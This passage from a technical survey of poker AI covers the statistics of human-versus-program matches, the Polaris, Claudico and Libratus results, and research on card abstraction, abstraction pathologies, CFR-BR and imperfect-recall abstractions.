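| Claudico, 2015 | no-limit | four specialists | 80,000 | −92 | ±100 |
| Libratus, 2017 | no-limit | four specialists | 120,000 | +147 | ±80 |

Only the Libratus result is clearly distinguishable from a draw.

### How much of a result is luck

In Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, the standard deviation of a single hand of limit hold'em between strong players is about 5,000 mbb, or five big blinds. Billings and colleagues put it at about 6,000 mbb in their matches. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so the 95% margin after 7,030 hands is

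1.96 × 6,000 / √7,030 ≈ 140 mbb/g.

With a standard deviation of 6,000 mbb/g, a player would need (1.96 × 6,000 / 48)² ≈ 60,000 hands to show with 95% confidence that an edge of 48 mbb/g is real, or 300 hours at 200 hands an hour. No-limit requires even more hands. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports a standard deviation of about 26 big blinds per hand in matches between programs, which gives a margin of ±180 mbb/g even after 80,000 hands.

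Organisers reduce the effect of luck by dealing duplicate hands. Two people in separate rooms play the same deals against the program from opposite seats, so when one person is dealt good cards, the program gets those cards against the other. In limit hold'em, the average of the two results has a standard deviation of about 1,800 mbb, compared with about 3,500 for two unrelated hands. The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a match with duplicate hands needs about a quarter as many.

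Analysts can also correct for luck after the match. Suppose a player needs a card that comes one time in five, and an analyst estimates that the hand is worth 10 big blinds if the card comes and −2 if it does not, an average of 0.4. The analyst subtracts 9.6 from the player's result if the card comes and adds 2.4 if it does not. These corrections average zero, so they favour neither side even if the estimates are poor. An analyst who knows the program's strategy can also average the result over all the hands the program might have held, weighting each by how likely the program was to bet the same way with it. AIVAT, a method by Burch and colleagues, combines both ideas and corrects for the program's random choices of action.

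In a match between professionals and DeepStack, a no-limit program, using AIVAT to correct the results for luck cut the standard deviation by 85%, as much as playing about 44 times as many hands would have. DeepStack's winnings were 492 ± 220 mbb/g before the correction and 486 ± 40 after it. In tests between programs, Burch and colleagues took AIVAT's estimates from a tiny abstraction that could not tell most card situations apart, and the standard deviation still fell by 68%. Merging so many situations made the correction less precise but did not bias it.

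### The limit matches

Billings and colleagues tested PsOpti1 against Gautam Rao, one of the most successful online players of the time. The program sorted each player's hands into seven buckets in every round after the first. Rao's usual aggressive style failed because the program would call to the end with as little as a jack or queen high. After 3,700 hands he was 200 small bets behind (a small bet equals the big blind). He stopped to reassess, then played less aggressively and won 600 small bets in the next 1,100 hands, which he attributed partly to good cards.

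Rao knew that the program never adapted, so he could test it methodically without the risk that it would learn to exploit predictable play. Billings and colleagues thought that a master who understood the design might win 200 mbb/g or more in the long run. But neither they nor Rao traced his gains to a particular bucket. Rao advised adding an opponent model.

The programs also played more than 100 volunteers, many of whom found the programs' unusual style exasperating and played worse after a few unlucky hands. One experienced player, after losing a 1,000-hand match, said that the program had figured him out, although it had no way to do so. Some of the programs' winnings therefore came from their opponents' frustration, and those winnings are not evidence about the quality of the buckets. Billings and colleagues report only one bucketing fault, which they found after two of their own programs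 played each other. PsOpti2, which should have been the better approximation, lost to PsOpti1 by 90 mbb/g. When the researchers examined PsOpti2's play, they found programming errors and signs of poor bucket assignments for the first betting round.

Polaris, also from the University of Alberta, played Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in July 2007. According to the university's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, the humans won two of the four sessions, lost one and drew one. They finished $395 ahead, or about 10 mbb/g with a $10 big blind. Johanson later reanalysed the hands with an earlier form of luck correction. The table gives Polaris's results in mbb/g.

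| Session | Polaris's strategy | Chips | After luck correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | near-equilibrium | +7 | +47 |
| 2 | aggressive | +91 | +62 |
| 3 | switching between several | −82 | +32 |
| 4 | near-equilibrium | −57 | +65 |

After the correction, Polaris is ahead in every session, significantly in all but the third. Laak and Eslami found the aggressive strategy much harder to play against than the near-equilibrium one, although its card abstraction was only a quarter of the size. The corrected scores, each with a margin of about ±50, don't show this difference. The players may have been reacting to the cards as much as to the strategy.

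In 2008, an improved Polaris played seven limit hold'em specialists, including Matt Hawrilenko, whom other professionals widely considered the best in the world at the game. Polaris won three of the six matches, lost two and drew one. The University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* gives the margin of one loss as 25.5 small bets, when a margin of 25 would have been a draw. After the luck correction, three of the five matches that Johanson could analyse were significant wins for Polaris.

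Polaris's change from defeat in 2007 to victory in 2008 is poor evidence about merging. In between, the Alberta group changed the card buckets, doubled the size of the largest abstraction, and let Polaris switch between five strategies in response to its opponent. Polaris's corrected average lead also changed little, from about 52 mbb/g in 2007 to 61 in the five matches from 2008, with a margin of roughly ±27 each time, though the 2008 opponents were specialists.

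### Claudico: merged hands or missing bets?

In 2015 Claudico, a no-limit program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost 732,713 chips to Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, with a big blind of 100 chips. The loss was significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level. The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a statistical tie. But narrowly missing significance is not evidence that the two sides were equal, and the best estimate is still a loss of 92 mbb/g.

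Sam Ganzfried, one of Claudico's three developers, describes its worst hands in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*. In one, Claudico folded an ace and a four of the same suit before the flop, after putting in about half of its chips. Calling would have been profitable if the hand won about one time in four, and against the opponent's pair of nines it would have won one time in three. Claudico's bet translation had rounded the opponent's raise down to a smaller size, so the program looked up a strategy for a pot in which it had put about 7,000 chips instead of nearly 10,000. In another hand, Claudico treated a raise just below its smallest prepared size as a call, and later folded a strong hand after putting in three quarters of its chips.

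These mistakes came from restricting the bet sizes, and finer card buckets would not have helped. Ganzfried and Polk went through the logs of both hands and agreed that the plays would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size that Claudico's strategy assumed. Polk considered this mismatch the program's biggest weakness.

A third hand showed how much a fault in merging can matter. With three spades on the table and no spade in its hand, Claudico bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700. As an earlier section described, the program put all its weakest river hands in one bucket, whether or not they contained a spade.

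A bluff that wins 1,700 or loses 19,000 makes money only if the opponent calls less than 8.2% of the time. Suppose the public cards are the jack, ten and four of spades, the king of clubs and the queen of hearts, and the opponent may have any of 200 hands but calls only with a flush headed by the ace or king. If the program has no spade, 17 of the 200 hands are such flushes (8.5%). If it has the three of spades, the opponent cannot have that card with the ace or king, which leaves 15 flushes among 198 hands (7.6%).

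| Program's hand | Chance of a call | Average result of the bluff |
|---|---|---|
| three and two of clubs | 8.5% | −60 chips |
| three of spades, two of clubs | 7.6% | +132 chips |

With a bet of this size, two hands in the same bucket should be played in opposite ways. Smaller bets reduce the problem, because the opponent calls with many more kinds of hand and one missing card matters less. Claudico's developers removed the very large bets partway through the match, but Kim told Ganzfried afterwards that, by the players' own analysis, those bets had been profitable. Poker books also condemn calling the big blind as a first action, yet the players' analysis suggested that Claudico had gained from the hands it played that way. An expert's criticism of a play is therefore a good reason to examine it, but does not prove that the play loses money.

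Claudico also merged hands after the flop and turn. Its developers used the method from *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing* (Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015), which first groups similar flops and then clusters the private hands within each group. None of the three problem hands traces back to these merges. This is only weak evidence that the merges were harmless, because opponents find it much harder to notice a merge that loses a little in many hands than one that leads to a spectacular bluff.

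### Libratus and its overnight additions

Libratus, a later program from Carnegie Mellon, beat four specialists by 147 mbb/g overall in January 2017, and beat each of them individually. Two of the four, Kim and Les, had also played Claudico. If the hands are independent, an overall margin this large would arise by chance about twice in ten thousand matches. Brown and Sandholm say in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus merged no hands in the first two betting rounds. For the last two, it had a strategy computed in advance with merged hands, but used it only to estimate what hands were worth. It worked out its actual play during the game without merging any hands.

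*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) credits the win to this calculation during play, which a later section explains. The match result alone is not enough to separate the effect of this calculation from that of other changes, such as a more detailed set of bets. Brown and Sandholm's tests against an earlier program, Baby Tartanian8, separate these effects better. Libratus lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/g when it used only the strategy computed in advance. It won by 59 ± 28 when it also recalculated during play but used only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes, and by 63 ± 28 with the full method.

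Most of the gain therefore came from a step that added no new bet sizes, but that step both stopped merging hands in the later rounds and recalculated the strategy for those rounds. Baby Tartanian8 did not try to exploit the rounding of bets, whereas people playing against Claudico did. In a small poker game, Brown and Sandholm computed an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/g when an unexpected bet was rounded and 119 mbb/g when a new response was calculated.

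In the first two rounds, Libratus usually rounded its opponents' bets to prepared sizes, and it used the professionals' play to find gaps among those sizes. Each day it chose several first-round bet sizes to work on overnight, based on how often the professionals had bet them and how far they were from the nearest prepared size. It computed equilibrium play after each one, and by morning it added those for which the calculation had come close enough to a solution.

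For most of the bet sizes Libratus added, the calculation also let the opponent choose a standard size, so the new strategy did not assume they would always choose the added one. Libratus sometimes left out the standard size, which was riskier, and then used the resulting strategy only against an opponent who chose the added size most of the time.

The professionals' bets determined which parts of its strategy Libratus improved, but not how it responded. Brown and Sandholm avoided training it to exploit the professionals' habits, because a program that does so usually becomes exploitable itself. They say that the additions to its strategy work against any opponent. This method is better at finding missing bet sizes than badly merged hands, because a bet of an unprepared size is visible as soon as someone makes it. An opponent may profit from a bad merge while making only ordinary bets, so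 the record doesn't show which bucket is at fault.

### Flaws that people miss

Even matches against professionals may reveal only a small part of what a strategy can lose. In 2007, Polaris used 8 or 12 percentile buckets per round. In the earlier comparison of features, every strategy with ten such buckets lost at least about 90 mbb/g to a best response. Laak and Eslami beat Polaris by 10 mbb/g, but the luck correction turned this into a loss of about 52. They each had only about 2,000 hands to find a weakness, whereas a best response is calculated from the entire strategy.

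Results also depend on the players. Among the professionals who finished their 3,000 hands against DeepStack, luck-corrected losses ranged from 70 ± 119 to 1,009 ± 184 mbb/g. The usual margin of error accounts for luck with the cards but not for the choice of players, so a match against two or four people cannot show how a program would do against others. The same players may also improve. Billings, the first author of the PsOpti2 paper, won 17 mbb/g in 1,147 early hands against the program and 170 mbb/g in 2,880 later ones, though the margins of error are too wide to rule out luck.

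### Choosing attributes by human results

Luck distorts match results more when a designer chooses among many attribute sets. Suppose a designer tries ten equally good sets against people in limit hold'em, with 1,000 hands for each. The standard error of each result is 5,000 / √1,000 ≈ 158 mbb/g. The best of ten such results is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the winning set would look about 240 mbb/g better than it is. To correct this, the designer can test the winning set again on new players and count only the second result.

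Small differences between sets take even more hands to measure. In matches between programs, Johanson and colleagues found a gap of 18.9 mbb/g between two kinds of features. Detecting a gap of that size with two separate series of ordinary hands against people would take

2 × (1.96 × 5,000 / 18.9)² ≈ 540,000 hands

for each set of features. Duplicate hands and the luck correction that Johanson used would cut this to about 15,000, still more than Polaris played in its two matches together. Programs can play ten million hands against one another without tiring.

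Bitan and Kraus chose the attributes for the Cheat Game by testing several subsets against people. They could defend testing on people by saying that they wanted a program that beats people. This is a good argument about what to measure, because exploitability is how much a strategy loses to its worst possible opponent, which a program may never meet. A strategy close to equilibrium can also win little from weak players, because it does not exploit their habits.

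But the reply holds only for opponents like those in the test, over matches of similar length. Rao needed thousands of hands to change his approach, whereas the Cheat participants played at most five matches. A program that will face the same people for months needs to be tested against people who have time to learn its habits. Human results are also too noisy to separate many similar attribute sets, even for a program that will play only beginners, so a designer could first narrow the list with matches between programs and then test the last two or three against people.

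## Does keeping more information always give a stronger strategy?

Waugh and colleagues showed in 2009 that a player who can tell more hands apart may end up with a strategy that loses more to a best response. They called these cases abstraction pathologies. Researchers who get more memory usually use it to add buckets, and for years this seemed to work, since the group that solved the largest abstract game won the Annual Computer Poker Competition nearly every time.

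The finding is about refining an abstraction, which means keeping every distinction it makes and possibly adding more. Splitting the bucket "jack or queen" in two is a refinement, but moving the queen from the jack's bucket to the king's is not, because the player can now tell the queen from the jack but no longer from the king. Refining an abstraction never removes a strategy, since a player who can tell the jack from the queen can still play them the same way. Even so, solving the refined game can produce a worse strategy.

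### The Leduc results

Waugh and colleagues used Leduc hold'em, the six-card game described earlier, because a computer can solve it exactly. Each player antes one chip. Bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second, after the public card appears, with at most one bet and one raise per round. Player 1 acts first in both rounds.

Each abstraction's label lists the private cards, with dots between the buckets. J.Q.K keeps the three ranks apart, JQ.K merges the jack and the queen, and JQK merges all three. These three abstractions also reduce the public card to whether it pairs the player's private card. FULL merges nothing. In a pair of labels, the first is player 1's abstraction and the second is player 2's, so in JQ.K–FULL player 1 merges the jack and the queen while player 2 merges nothing.

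For each pair, they solved the abstract game and calculated how exploitable player 1's strategy was in the full game, in thousandths of a two-chip bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses the ante, which is 500 in these units.

| Player 1's view | Player 2's view | Strategy the solver found | Least exploitable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.Q.K | FULL | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| JQ.K | JQ.K | 272.2 | 272.2 |
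| JQ.K | J.Q.K | 274.1 | 273.8 |
| J.Q.K | J.Q.K | 359.9 | 357.7 |
| J.Q.K | JQ.K | 401.3 | 340.3 |
| FULL | J.Q.K | 491.0 | 482.7 |
| JQK | JQK | 755.8 | 710.1 |

Player 1's exploitability rises by almost a third, from 272.2 to 359.9, when both players keep the jack and the queen apart instead of merging them. The effect is largest when player 1 merges nothing. If player 2 then has the J.Q.K view, player 1's exploitability is 491.0, about nine times as high as when the players swap views.

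Refinement often helps too. Going from JQK for both players to J.Q.K for both cuts exploitability by more than half. But the loss from refinement isn't limited to player 1's seat. In *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games*, Waugh (2009) reports an average exploitability over both seats of 266.5 with the jack and queen merged and 320.4 with them separate.

An abstract game can have many equilibria, and the solver returns whichever it reaches, so it might have missed a good equilibrium in the refined game. Waugh and colleagues therefore wrote a linear program that finds the abstract equilibrium with the lowest exploitability in the full game. The last column of the table shows the results, taken from the corrected version of the paper because the version first published had errors in this column. Even with these equilibria, refining player 1's view from JQ.K to J.Q.K raises exploitability from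 273.8 to 357.7 when player 2 has the J.Q.K view.

The choice of equilibrium can matter a lot, as the J.Q.K–JQ.K row shows. But finding the best one takes as much work as solving the game with player 2 unabstracted, which would give the much better strategy in the first row.

Waugh and colleagues found the same effect when they added bet sizes to a no-limit version of Leduc. With only all-in bets, player 1's exploitability was 238.0 thousandths of the smallest bet. Letting both players also bet the size of the pot raised it to 373.3. Adding bets of half and twice the pot then lowered it to 94.0.

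### A game with two rows and four columns

Waugh and colleagues explain the cause with a much simpler game. One player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. The table gives what the row player wins from the column player.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the row player picks B with probability *p*. The row player's average winnings are then 7 against column *a*, 2 + 8*p* against *b*, 8 − 3*p* against *c*, and 6*p* against *d*. The row player wants to make the smallest of these as large as possible. That happens at *p* = 8/9, where the winnings against *c* and *d* are equal, and it guarantees an average of 5.33.

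Suppose an analyst simplifies the game by giving the column player only *a* and *b*. In this smaller game, the row player can guarantee 7 with any *p* of at least 5/8, so all those strategies are equilibrium strategies. They are not equally good in the full game. At *p* = 5/8, the column player can hold the row player to 3.75 by playing *d*. The full game's equilibrium strategy is *p* = 8/9, and *p* = 1 guarantees 5.

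Now suppose the simplified game also allows column *c*. The row player's best strategy becomes *p* = 6/11, where *b* and *c* give equal payoffs. In the full game, this strategy earns only 6 × 6/11 = 3.27 against column *d*, which is worse than any equilibrium strategy of the coarser game.

| Columns allowed | *p* | Guaranteed in the simplified game | Guaranteed in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
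| *a*, *b* | 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Each added column brings the simplified game's value closer to the true value, even while the strategy gets worse. Column *c* does well against row B, so adding it moves the row player towards row A. The simplified game leaves out column *d*, which would punish that move.

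Giving the row player more choices can lower the guaranteed payoff even more. Suppose the row player has only B and the column player only *c*. Playing B guarantees the row player 5 in the full game. If the analyst adds row A, the row player always plays A, because it wins 8 against *c*. In the full game, the column player can then play *d*, which leaves the row player with 0.

In both cases the row player prepares for an opponent who cannot use column *d*, and the refined game gives the row player more reason, or more opportunity, to rely on that restriction. Merging an opponent's information states has the same effect as removing columns because it also removes strategies. In Leduc, a player 2 with the J.Q.K view and an unpaired queen must play the same way whether the public card is a jack or a king. A player 1 who sees everything can exploit this, but a real opponent can respond to the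 public card.

### When refinement cannot hurt

As an earlier section noted, the problem disappears if player 2 keeps the full game. Write *Σ*₂ for the set of all player 2's strategies in the full game, and *v* for player 1's value in it. In this notation, player 1's exploitability is

*ε*(*σ*₁) = *v* − min *u*₁(*σ*₁, *σ*₂),

where the minimum is over all *σ*₂ in *Σ*₂. Let *F* be the set of strategies player 1 can use with the finer abstraction and *C* the set for the coarser one. Let *σ*ᶠ and *σ*ᶜ be player 1's equilibrium strategies in the two abstract games. The proof by Waugh and colleagues has three steps.

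1. In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, an equilibrium strategy has the best worst case of all the strategies available. Player 2 has all of *Σ*₂ in both abstract games, so the worst case there is also the worst case in the full game. Therefore *σ*ᶠ has the best full-game worst case in *F*, and *σ*ᶜ has the best in *C*.
2. Every strategy in *C* is also in *F*. If two information states share a bucket in the finer abstraction, they share one in the coarser abstraction too, so a strategy that plays each coarse bucket alike also plays each fine bucket alike.
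3. The best worst case in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one. Hence *v* − *ε*(*σ*ᶠ) ≥ *v* − *ε*(*σ*ᶜ), and so *ε*(*σ*ᶠ) ≤ *ε*(*σ*ᶜ).

If player 2's information states are also merged, the proof fails at step 1. The solver then finds the strategy with the best worst case against the merged opponent, but that strategy may not have the best worst case against the real one.

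The theorem guarantees only that the refined strategy is no more exploitable. The strategy may not improve at all, because playing well may not require the extra distinction. The theorem is a sound basis for comparing abstractions as long as each one merges only one player's states. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines its abstractions this way. Fu and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for games like hold'em and use it to rate abstractions by the best result each could achieve.

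### Solving against an opponent who sees everything

The theorem suggests solving the game with buckets for one player and none for the other. In limit hold'em, however, ordinary CFR would need about 140 terabytes of memory to store the unabstracted opponent's strategy and regrets, even after merging hands that differ only by suit. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) introduces CFR-BR, where BR stands for best response, which avoids this memory requirement.

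In CFR-BR, the player with buckets learns by CFR as usual. In each iteration, the opponent plays a best response to that player's current strategy and can tell every hand apart.

The proof that CFR works requires only that neither player's average regret stays above zero in the long run. An opponent who plays a best response in every iteration meets this condition. Each response earns the most possible against the player's current strategy, so no fixed strategy could have earned more over all the iterations. The player's average strategy therefore approaches an equilibrium strategy of the game in which the opponent has no buckets. By step 1 of the proof above, this is the least exploitable strategy the player's buckets can express.

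The program also needs no regret totals for a best response, and it can discard the response after using it. But computing one best response for all of limit hold'em took 76 days of processor time, and CFR needs a great many iterations. Johanson and colleagues reduced the work by splitting the game into a trunk, which contains the early betting rounds, and the subgames that follow it, one for each set of public cards.

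1. Draw one set of public cards at random.
2. Calculate the opponent's best response in that subgame only, including every card that could still come.
3. Update the player's strategy in the subgame by CFR, and discard the opponent's response.
4. Update both players' strategies in the trunk by CFR.

The opponent in the trunk is a learner, because computing an exact best response there would require going through every possible set of public cards. Johanson and colleagues prove that the method still converges with high probability. With the first two rounds in the trunk, the opponent takes up 936 megabytes for the trunk and less than 3 more for each subgame. On a machine with 48 processors, each working on a different subgame, the total is 1.07 gigabytes instead of 140 terabytes.

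They checked the method on a shortened hold'em with only two betting rounds, which CFR can solve without merging anything but suits. With five buckets per round, ordinary CFR with both players merged gave a strategy exploitable for 144 mbb/g. When they left the opponent unabstracted, both ordinary CFR and CFR-BR reached 81. So 81 mbb/g of the loss came from the player's own buckets, and the other 63 came from preparing for an opponent with the same buckets. With a larger abstraction of 570 buckets, in which players forget earlier buckets, exploitability was 103 mbb/g with both players merged and 25 with the opponent unabstracted.

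CFR-BR also avoids what Johanson and colleagues call overfitting, where a strategy becomes more exploitable in the full game even as it gets closer to equilibrium in the abstract game. When they ran ordinary CFR on limit hold'em with ten buckets per round, the strategy's exploitability in the full game fell to 277 mbb/g after about 45 minutes, then climbed to 305. CFR-BR reached about 93 mbb/g in the same abstraction.

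But CFR-BR strategies play worse against ordinary opponents. With ten buckets, they lost about 25 mbb/g to the ordinary CFR strategy with the same buckets. The ordinary strategies also lost less than the CFR-BR strategies to a program whose abstraction was a hundred times larger. An equilibrium of the abstract game cannot lose on average to any strategy that uses the same buckets, whereas a CFR-BR strategy gives up some winnings to protect itself against an opponent who doesn't use buckets.

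### Different buckets for the two players

There are many intermediate choices between giving both players the same buckets and giving the opponent no buckets. Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, tested some of them in limit hold'em. They used three abstractions, with 5, 8 and 12 percentile buckets per round, and solved all nine pairings of a player's abstraction with an opponent's using CFR. They then used CFR-BR to produce three more strategies whose opponent had no buckets. They calculated every strategy's exploitability and played each pair of strategies against each other for 200 million hands.

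The table gives each strategy's exploitability in mbb/g and, in brackets, its average result against the nine CFR strategies.

| Player's buckets | Opponent has 5 | Opponent has 8 | Opponent has 12 | Opponent has none (CFR-BR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 317 (−16) | 283 (−17) | 234 (−20) | 122 (−38) |
| 8 | 380 (+1) | 313 (0) | 256 (−2) | 101 (−23) |
| 12 | 436 (+19) | 379 (+19) | 289 (+16) | 87 (−12) |

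In the first three columns, giving the player more buckets makes the strategy more exploitable. In the last column it makes the strategy less exploitable, as expected from the theorem. Giving the opponent more buckets always lowers exploitability, but it also lowers winnings.

The strategy with 5 buckets for the player and 8 for the opponent is slightly less exploitable than the one with 12 for both, although CFR used 537 megabytes for the first and 4,708 for the second. Bard and colleagues call results like this the first abstraction pathologies found outside a toy game. The 12 percentile buckets do not refine the 5 or the 8, because their boundaries fall in different places. The table therefore shows that a larger abstraction can be worse, which matters to a designer with memory to spare, but it does not isolate the effect of splitting a bucket.

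The strategy that wins the most, with 12 buckets for the program and 5 for the opponent, is also the most exploitable. The least exploitable one, with 12 buckets for the program and no abstraction for the opponent, loses 2 mbb/g to the strategy with 5 buckets for both players. A designer therefore has to decide which opponents to prepare for. Bard and colleagues suggest giving the opponent a fine abstraction where the worst case would be a disaster, for example where people could be hurt. If the opponents are unlikely to find the program's weaknesses, the designer can do better by using the memory for the program's own buckets.

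### Learning an opponent's habits from limited data

More buckets can also hurt a program that learns how a particular opponent plays, because each bucket contains fewer examples. Bard and colleagues tested this with an opponent that overvalued winning pots and used 8 buckets per round. They recorded between 10,000 and 10 million of its hands, built models of its play with 5, 8 or 12 buckets, and computed a counter-strategy from each model. They kept the exploitability of all the counter-strategies equal within the 12-bucket game so that only the model differed.

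With 10,000 or 100,000 recorded hands, the 5-bucket model produced the highest winnings, even though the opponent used 8 buckets. The 8-bucket model caught up at a million hands and was ahead at 10 million. The 12-bucket model did poorly at every data size because it spread the data more thinly without matching any distinction the opponent made.

### Why larger abstractions kept winning competitions

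Waugh's thesis offers an explanation of why pathologies had not caused problems in the competitions. He formed 25 Leduc strategies from every pairing of the five abstractions and had them all play one another from both seats. The strategy that kept the jack and queen apart for both players finished seventh in total winnings, two places above the one that merged them, although it was more exploitable. Across all 25, the correlation between exploitability and ranking by winnings was only 0.15. One strategy had an exploitability of 620, worse than folding every hand, and still finished twelfth.

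The best competition programs mostly played a fixed strategy close to equilibrium instead of attacking their opponents' weaknesses. They won when opponents made outright mistakes, meaning plays that a sensible player would never make against any sensible opponent. Waugh therefore proposed measuring a strategy by its domination value, the most it can lose to an opponent who plays an equilibrium of the full game. Domination value tracked the tournament results far better than exploitability did. Refining an abstraction can raise domination value as well as exploitability, but strategies from larger abstractions tended to make fewer mistakes.

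### How often it happens in large games

In full-size limit hold'em, pathologies seem uncommon when both players' abstractions grow together. Johanson and colleagues report that once researchers could calculate exact best responses in that game, they found few pathologies with the usual methods of building buckets. In Bard and colleagues' table, exploitability falls from 317 to 313 to 289 as both players go from 5 to 8 to 12 buckets. That is a drop of only 9%, although the 12-bucket game has 33 times as many information states as the 5-bucket game. With CFR-BR, the same increase in the player's buckets cuts exploitability by 29%, so much of the benefit of the extra buckets is lost when the opponent has the same ones.

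*Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that strength generally rises with the size of an abstraction, but not always. On the last betting round of no-limit hold'em, grouping hands by their chance of winning gave an exploitability of 0.53% of the pot with 20 buckets, 0.33% with 50 and 0.19% with 200. In *Abstraction Agent* (2026), Li and Huang had a language model choose the features used to form the buckets. In two situations with one card to come, going from 20 buckets to 100 cut exploitability from 4.4% of the pot to 0.4% in one and from 13.6% to 1.0% in the other.

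Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, used Kuhn poker with 256 cards and Leduc with 13 ranks. Exploitability generally fell as they added buckets, whether they used their own method or grouped hands by strength. When they assigned hands to buckets at random, as a baseline, adding buckets did not help in Kuhn and helped only slightly in Leduc. The number of buckets therefore matters much less if the buckets do not separate hands that call for different play.

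None of these experiments contradicts Waugh and colleagues, and Kim and Sandholm warn that a finer abstraction sometimes produces a worse strategy. The 2026 experiments merged hands for both players, a setting where large games had already shown few pathologies. Most of them also built each set of buckets separately, so the 50-bucket version does not just split the buckets of the 20-bucket one. The experiments therefore show that larger abstractions usually do better, but not how often a true refinement makes a strategy worse.

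## What happens when a player is made to forget earlier information?

On the river, a poker program can describe a player's hand by its current state alone or also by how it developed. The first CFR program included the history, giving each river hand one of 10,000 sequences of bucket numbers, such as 3-7-7-2. Storing all these sequences takes memory that could be used to describe the current hand more finely, so in many later programs the players forget their earlier buckets. Kevin Waugh and others proposed this for poker in 2009 and found only a small gain, as Johanson and colleagues recount. By 2016 it had become the leading approach among no-limit programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, according to Kroer and Sandholm.

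A player has perfect recall if they remember everything they have seen and done. Real card games have perfect recall because their rules can't make a person forget. An abstract game can let players forget, and if any player does, the game has imperfect recall. Two hands can then be in different buckets on the flop and in the same bucket on the turn. In the poker abstractions discussed here, players forget only their earlier card buckets and still remember all the betting.

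Johanson and colleagues illustrate the choice with a small example. A player gets a private card from either the top or the bottom half of the deck, and later sees a public card. Suppose the abstraction allows four buckets after the public card. A player who remembers which half the private card came from has two buckets for hands that started low and two for hands that started high. These buckets can overlap in strength, because a low card that improves may now be stronger than a high card that does not. A player who forgets can use all four buckets to divide the current hands by strength without overlap.

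### What one river bucket costs

The memory a bucket needs depends on how many betting situations it can occur in. Limit hold'em has 8 such situations before the flop, 70 on the flop, 630 on the turn and 5,670 on the river, so removing one river bucket frees enough memory for 9 turn buckets or 81 flop buckets. Johanson and colleagues give the equivalent number of preflop buckets as 567, which assumes ten betting situations before the flop, the number in each later round for a given sequence of earlier bets. With eight, the equivalent is about 700.

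They used this to compare two abstractions of almost exactly the same size, about 57.3 million information states each.

| Round | Betting situations | Buckets if the player remembers | Information states | Buckets if the player forgets | Information states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the flop | 8 | 10 | 80 | 169 | 1,352 |
| flop | 70 | 100 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 630,000 |
| turn | 630 | 1,000 | 630,000 | 9,000 | 5,670,000 |
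| river | 5,670 | 10,000 | 56,700,000 | 9,000 | 51,030,000 |

Giving up 1,000 river buckets frees 5.67 million information states, enough for 8,000 more buckets on the turn (5.04 million), 8,900 more on the flop (623,000) and 159 more before the flop (1,272). The player who forgets can therefore distinguish all 169 kinds of starting hand and has 90 times as many flop buckets.

A player who remembers earlier rounds cannot give up early distinctions to make finer ones later, because every distinction in an early round multiplies the number of buckets in all later rounds. With 169 starting buckets, splitting each bucket into only four in each of the three later rounds already produces 169 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 10,816 buckets in the last round.

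Forgetting makes clustering harder. If players remember, the program can cluster the hands within each earlier bucket separately, but if they forget, it has to cluster all 2.4 billion river hands at once. Johanson and colleagues used a version of k-means that skips many distance calculations by applying the triangle inequality.

### Twelve abstractions of the same size

Johanson and colleagues built twelve abstractions of this size. They combined three kinds of feature for the first three rounds (percentile buckets, earth mover's distance and opponent groups) with two for the river (percentile buckets and opponent groups), and made a remembering and a forgetting version of each combination. They ran CFR on each abstraction for four days on a 48-processor computer, then played every pair of strategies against each other for ten million duplicate hands. They also ran CFR-BR on each abstraction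 for eight days.

The table gives each strategy's average winnings against the other eleven and its exploitability, both in mbb/g. The first number in each pair is for a player that remembers earlier information, and the second is for a player that forgets it.

| Features: early rounds, river | Average winnings (CFR) | Exploitability (CFR) | Exploitability (CFR-BR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| percentile, percentile | −8.1 / +1.4 | 288.9 / 358.2 | 89.6 / 94.8 |
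| percentile, opponent groups | −7.7 / +7.3 | 289.2 / 318.2 | 90.4 / 85.3 |
| earth mover's, percentile | −6.4 / +15.1 | 281.6 / 339.9 | 90.7 / 80.6 |
| earth mover's, opponent groups | −5.3 / +21.2 | 282.9 / 282.4 | 84.0 / 64.8 |
| opponent groups, percentile | −23.9 / +11.9 | 335.9 / 355.9 | 105.4 / 88.5 |
| opponent groups, opponent groups | −23.3 / +17.8 | 330.3 / 291.6 | 105.5 / 73.1 |

Every program that forgot earlier information beat every program that remembered it, by between 6.5 and 39.9 milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g), with a margin of error of 1.1 mbb/g. The best forgetting program, which used earth mover's distance and opponent groups, beat its remembering counterpart by 24.8 mbb/g.

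The exploitability of the same CFR strategies suggests no such advantage. Forgetting made the strategy more exploitable with four of the six feature sets and less exploitable with one. With the remaining set, earth mover's distance with opponent groups, the two versions tied at about 282. Under CFR-BR, forgetting made the strategy less exploitable with five of the six sets, and the two versions that had tied scored 64.8 and 84.0.

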